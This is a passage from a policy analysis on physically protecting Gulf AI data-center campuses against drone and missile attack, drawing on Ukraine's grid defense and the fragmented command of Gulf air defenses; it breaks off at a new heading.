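A campus has far more electricity than laser weapons need. At 30 percent efficiency, a 100-kilowatt laser draws about 330 kilowatts, or one three-thousandth of a 1-gigawatt site's supply. The laser still needs its own batteries or generator because an attack may cut the main supply.

A fixed site can also have permanent sensors. Raising the radar antenna in the earlier example from 5 meters to 30 would extend its line of sight from 38 to 52 kilometers for a drone flying at 50 meters, adding more than four minutes of warning against a Shahed. Crews can learn the terrain, measure the blind spots behind buildings and record normal air traffic. In the United States, the Pentagon is also starting with fixed sites, having chosen five bases in May for a pilot program of directed-energy weapons against drones.

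A large campus is hard to defend with short-range weapons. The Abu Dhabi campus, as originally planned, has a perimeter of about 20 kilometers. Weapons with a range of 3 or 4 kilometers can't cover it from the middle, so the defender might place seven lasers around the perimeter, one every 3 kilometers. But the drones can all come from the same side. If only three of the seven lasers are close enough to fire and each stops eight drones, an attack by 30 drones leaves six for the other defenses to stop.

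A drone shot down overhead can still fall on outdoor equipment, including equipment on roofs. Interceptor drones are the best outer layer because they can destroy a Shahed many kilometers from the fence. Guns closer to the campus would target any that get past. Lasers would add a low-cost way to shoot down drones on clear days.

These weapons cannot replace Patriot or THAAD, even in combination. A ballistic missile falling at 2 kilometers a second crosses Iron Beam's range in five seconds, about as long as the laser needs to burn through a much flimsier drone. Some of the Jerusalem Post's sources think lasers that can stop such missiles are five to ten years away, or more.

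### Nets, walls and spare parts

*Drone Threat to Data Centers*, by Nate Ernst, recommends passive protection for American data centers, with tensioned cables over cooling equipment, mesh cages around generators and concrete enclosures around critical power equipment. Cables and mesh make a drone explode before it reaches the equipment, and a detonation 20 feet (6 meters) from a cooling unit does much less damage than one on top of it.

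That advice suits small drones better than Shaheds. The distance at which a blast has a given strength grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight:

R₂ = R₁ × (W₂ / W₁)^⅓

If 6 meters is enough distance from a small drone carrying 1 kilogram of explosives, a Shahed carrying 50 kilograms would have to explode 22 meters away to have the same effect, which is farther than a net can hold it off. Thick walls can protect a transformer from fragments and near misses, but cooling equipment can't be sealed in concrete because it needs open air to release its heat.

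Spare parts are often a better investment. A large transformer can take two years or more to arrive, so a stored spare may prevent a very long outage. Suppose a spare costs $5 million and serves a tenth of a one-gigawatt site. At the earlier figure of $16 million a day for idle chips across the site, an outage in that tenth costs $1.6 million a day, so the spare pays for itself if it shortens the outage by just over three days. The spare has to be stored away from the transformer it would replace, or one attack could destroy both.

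Full duplication is much more expensive. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) describes fault-tolerant designs that double everything, including the AI hardware. By Epoch AI's figures for typical costs, a second gigawatt site would cost another $44 billion. Spreading the same chips among separate buildings costs less and still limits how much one fire can destroy, but each building needs its own power and cooling, because a hit on a shared substation would stop them all.

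### Going underground

Besides underground halls, Emirati officials are considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, according to Reuters. Operators in the United States, China and Europe already use old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so mountain sites would have to be in the north and northeast, in Ras Al Khaimah or Fujairah. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reports that the UAE is also considering building other infrastructure underground, including parts of Dubai's new airport.

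Burying the chips would protect them from drones that get past every other defense and, at sufficient depth, from many missiles. But a buried gigawatt cluster still gives off a gigawatt of heat, which pipes have to carry to cooling equipment on the surface, and power and data cables have to come in. An attacker who can't reach the chips could still shut them down by hitting the cooling plant. If the chips shut down before they overheat, the owner would have an outage instead of a $30 billion loss.

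Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project. A typical gigawatt site costs $14 billion without its computing hardware. If burial added half to that, the extra $7 billion would be worth paying, on hardware losses alone, only if it cut the chance of losing all $30 billion of chips by more than 23 percentage points over the life of the site. That is a large reduction, although counting lost business and the value of military work would lower the threshold. A site that opens a year late also loses a year of revenue in a market short of computing capacity.

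Burial therefore makes most sense for small, sensitive facilities, and the officials are reportedly considering something close to that for the mountains. It is also much easier before construction than after, so it would suit the later phases of the Abu Dhabi project better than the first. Brookings warns that even hardened sites may not withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply outside the fence.

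### Who may shoot down a drone

In the United States, a data center company may watch for drones but may not stop them. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying one without authority is a federal crime. Private users may not use jammers either. Ernst explains that the power to defeat drones belongs to the departments of defense, justice and homeland security and a few other designated bodies. A law passed in December 2025 extended that power to state and local police who complete federal training. Under a rule proposed in 2026, owners of critical infrastructure could ask for flight restrictions over their sites, but they still couldn't shoot down drones.

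The UAE controls the airspace over Abu Dhabi, so those rules don't decide who may fire there. The UAE's armed forces already shoot down Iranian drones. A private operator would need Emirati permission to use weapons, and Emirati regulators also control civil drones and radio transmitters. The government could put soldiers or police at the campus, or authorize a company's guards to work under military direction. G42's link to the national security adviser would make either arrangement easier.

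State crews are a safer choice than private guards because they can share the military's radar picture and are less likely to fire at a friendly aircraft from the base next door. A private guard using an interceptor drone could also become a lawful target if the campus runs military AI. Under the Red Cross's guidance, civilians who defend a military objective against enemy forces are taking part in the fighting and can lawfully be attacked while they do it. Guards would not become lawful targets by defending a purely civilian data center against an unlawful attack.

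The American Security Project points out that no legal framework defines what security the United States owes to privately owned, American-linked AI sites abroad, or who is liable if an attack disrupts them. OpenAI and Oracle therefore can't assume that Washington has to supply even a jammer. Any American crew at the campus would also need Emirati consent to operate.

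## What does the defense of Ukraine's power grid show?

Russia has been attacking Ukraine's power grid since the fall of 2022, and Ukraine has relied heavily on its allies' weapons to defend it. This is the longest test so far of allied air defense for fixed civilian infrastructure. By early 2026 Russia had carried out at least 64 mass attacks on the energy system, using about 12,700 drones and 2,900 missiles, according to DiXi Group (2026), a Ukrainian energy think tank.

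### The campaigns

The first campaign ran from September 2022 to March 2023. Russia fired mostly cruise missiles at power plants and at the high-voltage substations that route electricity between regions. About 10 million customers lost power on November 15, and on November 23 the whole system failed, leaving most of the country without electricity. Ukraine had few modern air defenses at the time. The first IRIS-T battery arrived from Germany in October, and the first NASAMS, a Norwegian-American system, arrived in November. Both work against drones and cruise missiles. The first Patriots came in April 2023, after the campaign ended.

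By the end of 2022, Ukraine had lost half of the 38 gigawatts of generating capacity it had when the invasion began. Re: Russia, a site that analyzes Russia and the war, attributes that loss to the occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and several thermal plants, which air defense could not have prevented.

Russia resumed its mass attacks in March 2024, when Ukraine was short of interceptors and an American aid package was stuck in Congress. A Wall Street Journal analysis from about that time, reposted by iSideWith, found that Ukraine had stopped 46 percent of Russian missiles over six months, down from 73 percent in the previous six months. The largest raids grew from 150 weapons in the spring to more than 230 in August, and Russia began to hit gas storage as well. Ukraine's available capacity fell to 12 gigawatts that year.

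The third campaign, from November 2024 to March 2025, added gas production to the targets, but Ukraine got through that winter with almost no power cuts. According to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), Oleksandr Kharchenko, director of the Energy Research Centre in Ukraine, told the outlet Business Censor that "almost everyone relaxed" afterwards.

The fourth campaign began in July 2025 and was far larger. On October 3, about 35 missiles and 60 drones temporarily knocked out some 60 percent of Ukraine's gas extraction, according to Rochan Consulting's *Russian strikes on Ukrainian energy CI*. Later that month, Russia shifted its main effort to electricity and heating. Ukraine had rebuilt its capacity to 17.6 gigawatts before the winter, but strikes in January and February cut it to below 10, while demand in severe frost exceeded 18. In Kyiv, about 6,000 apartment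 buildings with some two million residents had no heating for several days. The government did not lift the last restrictions on electricity use until May.

Russia resumed its attacks on Ukraine's power grid at the end of July 2026, earlier than in the previous two years (Aris, *The electric war*, 2026). The energy ministry counted more than 1,000 strikes between September and late November (ABC News, *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter*, 2026). On December 4, the grid operator extended round-the-clock outages to most regions (Vivdych, *Fix it, get hit again*, 2026). DiXi Group expects shortages to last until the end of March 2027 even if Russia launches no major new strikes, with a peak deficit of 6.7 gigawatts (Izvestia Ukraine, *Погодинні відключення світла в Україні триватимуть до кінця березня 2027 року*, 2026).

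### What the defenders stopped

Ukraine's interception rates differ greatly between weapons. The analyst Marcus Welsch compiles most of the available figures from Ukrainian Air Force reports and other data in a monthly monitor published with the Konrad Adenauer Foundation (2026), a German political foundation. The latest issue used in the table is *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX* (Welsch, 2026). Three of the ballistic missile figures come from other sources. The Financial Times reported the September 2025 figure, which Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective* (2025) repeats. The October 2025 figure, from RUSI's *Iskander*, covers only the first 24 days of the month. Kyiv Post calculated the fall 2026 figure, which appears in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

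| Month | Drones | Cruise missiles | Ballistic missiles | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 84% | 88% | 44% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| September 2025 | 87% | Not given | 6% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation, Ukrainska Pravda |
| October 2025 | 80% | Not given | 18% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation, RUSI |
| January 2026 | 83% | About 64% | 40% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| February 2026 | 87% | 64% | 30% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
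| April 2026 | Not given | Not given | 17% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| May 2026 | 91.5% | 78% | 26% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| June 2026 | 90% | 79% | 41% | Konrad Adenauer Foundation |
| July 2026 | 87% | 68% | 28% | Welsch |
| September–November 2026 | Not given | Not given | 8% | The New Voice of Ukraine |

These rates are approximate. The Financial Times put the ballistic rate for August 2025 at 37 percent, not 44, and analysts disagree on how many missiles Russia fired. For October 2025, the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's monitor counts 162 cruise and 108 ballistic missiles, while CSIS's *Russia’s Intense Air Campaign in October* counts 74 cruise and 148 ballistic.

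A defense can stop most of the weapons launched and still let through many of those that do the most damage. In July 2026 Russia launched 4,861 drones, 253 cruise missiles and 123 ballistic missiles. At the rates in the table, Ukraine stopped about 85 percent of them. Missiles made up only 7 percent of the launches but carried 72 percent of the explosive that got through.

The defense worked much better where Ukraine concentrated it. During the major attacks on Kyiv covered by the June monitor, defenders stopped 93 to 96 percent of the drones and 95 to 100 percent of the cruise missiles. According to Ukraine's General Staff, a single NASAMS battery has shot down more than 300 missiles and drones (Mukhina, 2026, *One Western air-defense battery has shot down more than 300 Russian missiles*). But Ukraine intercepted no ballistic missiles in the July 6 attack.

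### Why ballistic missiles get through

Patriot is the only system Ukraine has that can intercept the Iskander-M, Russia's main ballistic missile, according to a Ukrainian air force spokesman cited in the Associated Press article *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). Allies have not supplied THAAD. As of late 2025 Ukraine had only six Patriot batteries, so there is no defense against ballistic missiles in many of the places Russia attacks.

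This makes the averages misleading. RUSI examined 345 attacks with Iskanders or Kinzhals, a similar missile launched from aircraft, between September 2022 and October 2025. Ukraine stopped 24 percent of the missiles overall, but it stopped none in 273 of the attacks and all or most in 18. The rate for a single month, such as the 6 percent reported for September 2025, may therefore be low because Russia happened to fire at undefended towns. However, the rate also fell in areas that had Patriots, to 15 percent over all of 2024.

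Three explanations for the fall in 2025 have some support:

- Russia changed the flight path. The Financial Times reported that the missiles now fly normally and then dive steeply or maneuver near the target. The sideways force a missile can produce depends on air pressure against its body, ½ρv², where ρ is the density of the air and v the missile's speed. If a steeper dive doubled the speed, the missile could turn with four times the force. RUSI finds this plausible but notes that tests have pitted the PAC-3 interceptor against much faster missiles.
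- Russia may have improved its decoys. An Iskander can release six of them to confuse an interceptor's radar. RUSI found no concrete evidence of an improvement, though it would fit reports that Russia had updated the missile's software.
- Ukraine was saving interceptors. Crews that once fired two or three Patriots at each missile now probably fire one, according to Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?*. If one interceptor has a 40 percent chance of success, a second independent shot raises the chance to 64 percent. This can't fully explain the sudden drop in September, because the shortage was already there in August.

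Interceptor supply seems to matter most, judging by the figures for 2026. The interception rate recovered to about 40 percent in January, possibly after a delivery of PAC-3 interceptors, and dropped to 17 percent in April, when the Iran war had used up many of the interceptors Ukraine needed. It was back at 41 percent in June. If Russia's new flight path had defeated Patriot completely, the rate would not have recovered. The new path may still make each interceptor less likely to hit, and Welsch reports that Russia has since made the final dive much steeper.

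President Zelensky said in October that the United States had supplied only 12 Patriot interceptors a month in 2026, when Ukraine needed 150, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. supplied Ukraine with just 12 Patriot interceptor missiles per month* (2026). His request is realistic, because the Konrad Adenauer Foundation's monitor expected Russia to build about 960 ballistic and similar missiles in 2026, or 80 a month, and two interceptors for each would come to 160 a month.

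Money alone has not closed the gap in Ukraine's air defenses, because buyers are waiting for the same few factories that supply the Gulf. Since summer 2025, European allies and Canada have paid for American weapons for Ukraine through a NATO scheme called the Prioritized Ukraine Requirements List. Washington has also approved a sale of 500 PAC-3 interceptors for $2.1 billion, but they won't arrive until after 2030, according to Mukhina's *Why Ukraine’s new Patriot deal won’t solve its biggest air defense problem?* (2026).

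### Three levels of protection

Ukraine also protects its substations physically. A substation can cover dozens of hectares, so the heavier protection covers only the autotransformers, large transformers that link lines of different voltages and are hard to replace. In 2023 the government defined three levels:

1. Level I consists of sandbags and gabions, which are wire cages filled with sand or stone. It stops fragments.
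2. Level II is a concrete structure around the transformer. It should withstand a direct hit by an attack drone, as well as missile fragments.
3. Level III is a much larger permanent structure meant to survive a direct hit by an individual missile.

A Level II shelter costs less than $3 million, according to Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal in UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection*. But the price depends heavily on who builds it. The state grid company, Ukrenergo, paid up to 120 million hryvnias (about $3 million) per transformer on average, while a government agency reportedly paid 200 to 500 million hryvnias. A parliamentary commission found that the agency's prices were three to four times the market level.

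Level II shelters have performed well. Some have survived up to 20 drone hits, according to Shmyhal in Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*. Komersant's *Ukraine’s energy vulnerability* reports that Kharchenko visited a site the morning after six Shaheds attacked it and found it working. Officials have an interest in praising a program they ran, but the commission criticized the program's costs and still recorded only one case in which a missile penetrated a finished Level II shelter and destroyed the transformer. By October 2025, 69 autotransformers had gone into such shelters. Russia destroyed several others at sites with unfinished shelters.

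Shmyhal points out that a shelter costs about as much as one Patriot interceptor. A shelter can also survive repeated attacks, while an interceptor can be used only once. But Level II shelters aren't designed to withstand ballistic missiles, so they don't replace interceptors.

The Level III program failed before anyone could test the design. The agency signed contracts worth 98 billion hryvnias for 22 substations, or more than $100 million per substation. Foreign partners would not pay for an unproven design, and most of the work stopped in the summer of 2024. No structure was complete by October 2025. Kharchenko says that Level III costs three or four times as much as the equipment it protects, and that Ukraine would do better to keep spare equipment.

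Ukrenergo moved its first substation underground in 2026 and was working on a second, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars each, according to *Ukraine starts burying power substations ahead of a fourth winter of strikes* (Aris, 2026).

None of this works for a whole power plant. The head of the agency estimated that enclosing a large thermal plant would take about five years and require a sarcophagus like Chernobyl's. DTEK, Ukraine's largest private energy company, relies mainly on repairing its plants quickly, and its executive director says only air defense can protect them from missiles.

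### Repairs and imported power

Round-the-clock repairs and emergency equipment from Western partners brought the grid back from near collapse last winter, according to The New York Times' *How Russia’s Scorched-Earth Attacks Put Ukraine’s Power Grid Near Collapse* (2026). Ukrenergo has raised €725 million from international partners, part of it for shelters and part for a reserve of equipment that includes spare autotransformers. In November 2026, crews restored power to almost 15 million customers, according to h.ua's *Росія за три дні зими завдала понад 40 ударів по енергетиці України* (2026).

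Russia also attacks repair work. It has shelled individual substations for days and struck them again as soon as repairs began, and Ukrainian officials say it targets the crews as well. Quick repairs limit the damage from one raid, but when attacks recur every few days, crews and spare parts run short, just as interceptors do.

Ukraine also imports electricity from the European Union and Moldova. Imports rose from 415,000 megawatt-hours in November 2025 to a record 1.3 million in February 2026, and covered about 20 percent of consumption over the winter. February's total works out at an average of

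1,300,000 MWh / 672 hours ≈ 1,930 MW

which is 92 percent of Ukraine's import capacity of about 2,100 megawatts. Ukraine could hardly have imported more even if its neighbors had offered it, and new lines will mostly open after this winter. Russia has also struck the western transmission lines that carry imported power to the rest of the country.

### How Russia adapted

Before June 2025, Russia sometimes fired 90 to 120 missiles in a single raid. Rochan Consulting finds that it then switched to waves of 30 to 70 missiles within larger swarms of up to 800 drones, some of them decoys. The average share of missiles Ukraine stopped in each salvo fell from 46 to 34 percent because Russia relied more on ballistic missiles, even though the salvos were slightly smaller.

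On October 30, 2025, Russia launched 653 drones and 52 missiles at targets that included four large thermal plants. Ukraine stopped about 93 percent of them, but according to Re: Russia (2025), about 30 drones and 20 missiles still got through.

Russia keeps changing its mix of drones and missiles. In July 2026 it used fewer drones than in June but three times as many cruise missiles. It is also replacing propeller-driven Shahed types with jet-powered Geran-4 drones, which fly about three times as fast and can follow a target on their own if they lose contact with their operator.

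Russia's targets have also changed. In the first winter it tried to switch off the whole system by hitting Ukrenergo's main substations. By late 2025 it was trying to destroy individual plants, above all the thermal and hydroelectric plants that adjust their output to match demand. It also began hitting the smaller substations of regional power companies, few of which had any shelters. The regulator had not allowed these companies to charge customers for protection. Russia may have chosen these substations because the bigger ones now had concrete around them, but a Ukrainian intelligence official said it attacked them because it had enough drones to do so.

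Russia can reduce Ukraine's nuclear output without hitting a nuclear plant. In at least seven attacks, damage to the grid forced reactors to cut output or shut down.

### How far the comparison holds

The attacks on substations near nuclear plants are the closest parallel to an attack on a compute site. A campus that draws a gigawatt from the grid would also stop, or have to run on backup power, if an attacker destroyed the substation that feeds it. Level II shelters are a cheap way to protect the transformers that supply the campus, both inside and outside its fence. The shelters can't enclose the cooling equipment, just as they can't enclose a power plant.

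In other ways a campus is easier to defend than a grid. Ukraine has to spread its air-defense batteries across a country with thousands of possible targets, while a campus could have its own dense ring of short-range weapons. The results around Kyiv suggest that such a ring could stop nearly all cruise missiles and most drones. But one hit on a campus's shared substation or cooling plant could idle much of the site, whereas a grid can reroute power around a lost substation.

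Repairing a power grid is also closer to repairing a data center than it first appears. Smaller substations contain fairly standard equipment, but power plants don't. Manufacturers build many turbines and large transformers to order, and deliveries can take years. Ukraine has kept its grid running partly by collecting spares in advance. The owner of a data center campus can do the same for transformers and pumps, but hardly for $30 billion worth of chips. Ukraine also depends on repair crews who return to sites under fire. An American company's contractors might refuse to do that, especially after Iran told technology workers in the Gulf to leave their workplaces.

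Lost computing is, however, easier to replace from abroad than lost electricity. Ukraine can import only as much electricity as its cross-border lines can carry, while a cloud company can send users' requests to another continent through existing cables. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf managed to move their workloads, but far fewer sites could take over a gigawatt training run.

Ukraine's ballistic interception rate of 8 percent is also far below the 93 percent that the UAE reported in March. The UAE had THAAD above its Patriots and began the war with more interceptors, and Iranian missiles may maneuver less than Iskanders. The UAE's rate also comes from the first days of a war, whereas Ukraine had been under attack for years and its patron had other wars to supply. With American stocks so low, a long war could push the Gulf's interception rate down toward Ukraine's.

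The defense has not deterred Russia either. Deterrence by denial had its best chance of working in the winter of 2024–25, when the attacks achieved little, but Russia responded by building more drones and changing its methods. The grid's survival is also imperfect evidence that the defenses work, because Russia may have held back. Rochan Consulting notes that Russia has repeatedly stopped short of causing a complete collapse, perhaps because it hopes to control the country later. Iran would have no such reason to spare an American-run cluster.

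RUSI still sees some value in an unreliable defense. If planners can't tell whether all of their missiles will get through or none will, they can't count on destroying a particular target at a particular time. This matters little to Russia, which can try again the next week, but it would matter more to an attacker who had to disable a compute site immediately, for example to stop a training run before it finished.

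The Ukrainian case cannot show whether a tripwire works. A tripwire is a small force of the patron's soldiers whose deaths in an attack would be expected to draw the patron into the fight. Ukraine's own soldiers operate its Patriots, so Russia can attack a battery without killing an American crew.

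## Who commands the air defenses that protect Gulf hosts?

No single officer commands all the air defenses in the Gulf. Each host controls the batteries it owns, and the United States controls the ones its soldiers operate. Officers from several governments may have a few minutes to decide what to do about the same missile, whereas in Ukraine one government decides when to fire the Patriots.

### Warning, tracks and authority to fire

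People call almost any cooperation between these forces "integration", but the word covers three different things. Suppose a radar in Kuwait detects a missile heading for Bahrain, and the battery best placed to stop it is in Saudi Arabia. Alotaibi (2026), in *The Gulf Arab States Need a Shield Built for Limited Trust*, uses a similar case to show how borders cost the defenders time. The three states could share:

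- Warning. Kuwait tells the others that a missile is coming, roughly where it will land and when. Bahrain can sound its sirens and alert its crews, even if the estimate is off by several kilometers.
- Tracks. Kuwait's radar data go straight to the Saudi battery, precise and fresh enough to aim with. A missile falling at 2 kilometers a second covers a kilometer in half a second, so this takes fast links, matching data formats and synchronized clocks.
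- Authority to fire. One commander can order the Saudi battery to fire and the Bahraini batteries to wait, whoever owns them.

A country gives away little by sharing warnings of an attack. Sharing radar tracks reveals what its radar can see, and sharing the authority to fire lets a foreign officer use up its scarcest weapons.

### What the Gulf had before the war

The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. They signed a joint defense agreement in 2000 and set up a Unified Military Command in 2013, but each kept control of its own air defenses.

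Washington pushed the Gulf states to cooperate more closely on missile defense. In 2015, President Obama and the Gulf leaders committed to a region-wide early-warning system for ballistic missiles, and officials finished a study of it the next year. Frank Rose, a former American diplomat who worked on regional missile defense, recounts this in Manara Magazine's *Missile Defense in the Middle East*. He writes that by 2025 the Gulf states had some of the world's most advanced defenses but had largely not integrated them across national borders, which he blames on politics more than technology.

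In September 2025, Israel struck Doha, Qatar, with missiles that came from the northwest across Saudi territory, on a path that Qatar's defenses could not reach. According to the Stimson Center's *A Turning Point for Gulf Security*, the attack exposed gaps in radar coverage and poor coordination in the allied warning network. GCC defense ministers then called for a shared air picture in every operations center and faster work on ballistic missile warning, which implies that neither was fully working.

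Most of the cooperation that worked ran through U.S. Central Command (CENTCOM), which directs American forces in the Middle East. Its air operations center at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar has representatives from 17 countries. In late 2025, CENTCOM opened two air defense command posts, each with a single host country. DVIDS's *U.S.-Qatar Combined Command Post for air defense* (2025) shows the first, staffed by American and Qatari personnel, opening in November. The second opened in Bahrain a month later and handles operations as well as planning, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Bahrain Open New Bilateral Combined Command Post for Air Defense* (2025).

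On January 12, 2026, about seven weeks before the war, CENTCOM added a regional air defense cell inside the Al Udeid center. Americans and officers from partner countries work there together to plan exercises, run drills, respond to emergencies and pass on threat warnings, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Regional Partners Open New Air Defense Operations Cell in Qatar* (2026). The announcement mentions no power to order another country's battery to fire.

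When the war began, the Gulf states shared some warning information, mostly through the Americans. American and host crews could probably exchange tracks in some places, but the Gulf states had no dependable way to exchange them with one another. Nobody could order another country's battery to fire.

### What has changed since

Rose was more positive after the first days of fighting. In *The US built up its missile defenses* (Defense One, March 2026), Rose described the American, Israeli, Emirati, Qatari and Saudi systems as increasingly coordinated and credited years of joint exercises and data-sharing agreements. The high interception rates fit that view but don't prove it, because each host could have achieved them by defending its own territory well.

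Three months later, Alotaibi still found the defenses fragmented. Each Gulf state finds it easier to connect its systems to Washington's than to its neighbors', so the network runs through the United States instead of linking the Gulf states directly. It works as long as the United States has attention and equipment to spare for it.

On November 10, 2026, GCC defense ministers agreed to set up a forward command in Kuwait with dedicated forces. Xinhua's *GCC defense ministers approve establishment of forward command in Kuwait* (2026) traces the decision to an emergency meeting in April, at which GCC leaders asked for closer military coordination. The ministers have not disclosed the force's size or exact role, according to Gulf Times' *GCC converges for forward military command in Kuwait* (2026). Analysts consulted for Malvisi's *Will the GCC’s new military command in Kuwait strengthen Gulf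 defenses* (2026) think the command's success depends on troops, shared intelligence and authority to respond without long political consultations. The ministers have not announced that the command will have that authority, so each country apparently still decides for itself when to fire.

### Whose batteries they are

Five of the six Gulf states own Patriots, and two also own THAAD. The table combines Rose's list with CENTCOM's announcements up to January 2026.

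| Host | Patriot | THAAD | Air defense command post shared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| UAE | Yes | Yes | None announced |
| Qatar | Yes | No | Since November 2025 |
| Bahrain | Yes | No | Since December 2025 |
| Kuwait | Yes | No | None announced |
| Oman | No | No | None announced |

American soldiers operate additional batteries in the region, including Patriots at Al Udeid. Other states have also contributed, including Australia with radar aircraft, Ukraine with drone teams and reportedly Israel with a laser. Each contributing government can set conditions on what it provides.

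In American forces, the overall commander appoints an area air defense commander, normally the head of the air component, to run all air and missile defense. In the Gulf, that would normally be the head of U.S. Air Forces Central, who at the start of 2026 was Lieutenant General Derek France. This officer can delegate the authority to fire to regional or sector commanders, who can pass it to lower levels.

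The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* says the service wants one person in charge because splitting weapons among several commanders makes them less effective, and separating ballistic missile defense from the rest increases the risk of friendly fire. The Gulf's defenses are split among at least six commands, counting the United States and the five hosts that have Patriots.

CENTCOM can move American batteries to where they are most needed, but it can't move Saudi or Emirati ones. This became a limitation in March, when some hosts ran down their interceptors much faster than others. According to The Jerusalem Post, JINSA estimated that Bahrain might have used 87 percent of its Patriots, the UAE and Kuwait about 75 percent each, and Qatar only 40 percent. A common commander could have sent some of Qatar's interceptors to Bahrain, but Qatar's government had good reason to keep them because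 it could not know how long the war would last.

### Al Udeid, June 2025

Crews from two countries can fight well together without a common commander. On June 23, 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid, and American and Qatari Patriot batteries fired at the incoming missiles. About 44 American soldiers operated the American batteries and had two minutes to respond, according to Israel National News. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, believed it was the largest single Patriot engagement in American history. Yeni Şafak's *Repelling Iran's attack on US air base in Qatar* (2025) quotes Caine acknowledging that Qatari crews took part.

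CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025) announced that the batteries had defeated the attack without American or Qatari casualties. But one missile hit the base, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iranian Ballistic Missile Hit US Air Base in Qatar in June* later reported.

The conditions favored the defenders. American and Qatari crews both used Patriot, and the Americans had brought in extra batteries from Japan and South Korea and moved most people off the base beforehand. The crews had only one place to protect, so nobody had to choose between an American site and a Qatari one. Caine did not say how many interceptors they fired, so it is unclear whether the two countries divided the incoming missiles between them or sometimes fired at the same ones.

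### Kuwait, March 2026

Eight months later, coordination failed over Kuwait. Shortly after 7 a.m. local time on March 2, 2026, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

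TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter shot down three US F-15Es. Early rumors had blamed a ground battery. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* describes preliminary assessments that a single F/A-18 may have fired three missiles, one at each jet.

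Electronic identification should have prevented this. When a fighter's radar detects an aircraft, the fighter's "identification friend or foe" system sends a coded signal, and a friendly aircraft answers with another. Western forces change the codes at set times. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) raises a problem with the codes as one possible cause. CENTCOM opened an investigation, but the public accounts do not explain why the pilot fired.

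If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, the incident is weaker evidence about Patriot crews than it first seemed, but two allies in the same airspace still failed to coordinate. Shared tracks might have helped by marking the F-15Es as friendly on Kuwaiti screens, if someone had then warned the pilot in time.

Commanders can also reduce the risk to friendly jets by changing the rules for firing. Under "weapons tight", a crew may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile, while "weapons free" allows it to fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. The stricter rule protects friendly jets, but a drone may get through while the crew is checking. A campus near Al Dhafra Air Base would have this problem throughout a war, because its gun crews would be watching for drones while fighters took off and landed nearby.

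### Why the Gulf states hold back

Repeated disagreements have made it hard for Gulf governments to rely on one another. In 2017, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar, a fellow GCC member. An article in Georgetown Security Studies Review attributes the lack of integration among their air defenses to this mistrust, which keeps them from sharing sensitive military information.

The Gulf states also disagree about threats. Oman wants to remain a mediator, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE sometimes differ over Iran, Yemen or Israel. Barbara Slavin of the Stimson Center considers such differences a greater obstacle to a Gulf alliance than any external enemy. Qatar has a further reason for caution because Iran and Israel both attacked it in 2025, and the United States is Israel's closest ally.

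Both small and large states worry about sovereignty. Alotaibi explains that small states fear integration would put them under a bigger neighbor's control, while large states fear collective decisions would slow them down.

Radar data are sensitive because they reveal what a radar misses. A neighbor that receives every track for a few months can work out how far away the radar detects a low-flying drone and where hills or buildings block the radar's view. Anyone who stole the data could use those gaps to plan an attack like the one on Abqaiq. American law also restricts sharing, because much of the equipment is American and its data may cross borders only as Washington permits.

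Ministers can't confer in the few minutes before a missile lands, so a government that wants to share authority has to accept rules in advance under which someone else may use its weapons in a situation it can't foresee.

Alotaibi proposes starting with the steps that require the least trust. The Gulf states would first agree which radar data to share automatically and which to keep secret. They would then approve some responses in advance, while keeping a national veto, and share intelligence last. Access limits and audit logs would let small states check how their neighbors used the data. The plan is realistic, but the GCC has endorsed similar goals for years without achieving them, and a national veto is useful only if an officer can exercise it within seconds.

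### What shared tracks would save

The best argument for sharing tracks is that it saves interceptors. Without it, two countries defending the same stretch of coast may each fire two interceptors at one missile when two in total might be enough. A neighbor's radar may also detect the missile sooner, giving the crew time to fire one interceptor and check the result before firing another.

For the 537 ballistic missiles that the UAE engaged before the April ceasefire, checking first every time would reduce the average from two interceptors per missile to 1.2, at a kill probability of 80 percent:

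537 × (2 − 1.2) ≈ 430 interceptors saved

That is about eight months of the world's Patriot production. The real saving would be much smaller, because in the Gulf even an early track often leaves no time for a second shot. But with stocks this low, saving a quarter of that number would still be worth some loss of secrecy.

Against drones, a simple warning is almost as useful as a precise track. If a neighboring state reports a Shahed 150 kilometers from the campus, the crews there have almost 50 minutes to prepare, instead of the 12 they would get from their own low-mounted radar. Drones that fly straight across the water from Iran may not pass a neighbor's radar at all, but many take indirect routes. Drones damaged Amazon's sites in March, so data centers could benefit from shared warnings, the kind of sharing that Gulf states find easiest to accept.

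### Who decides for a data center?

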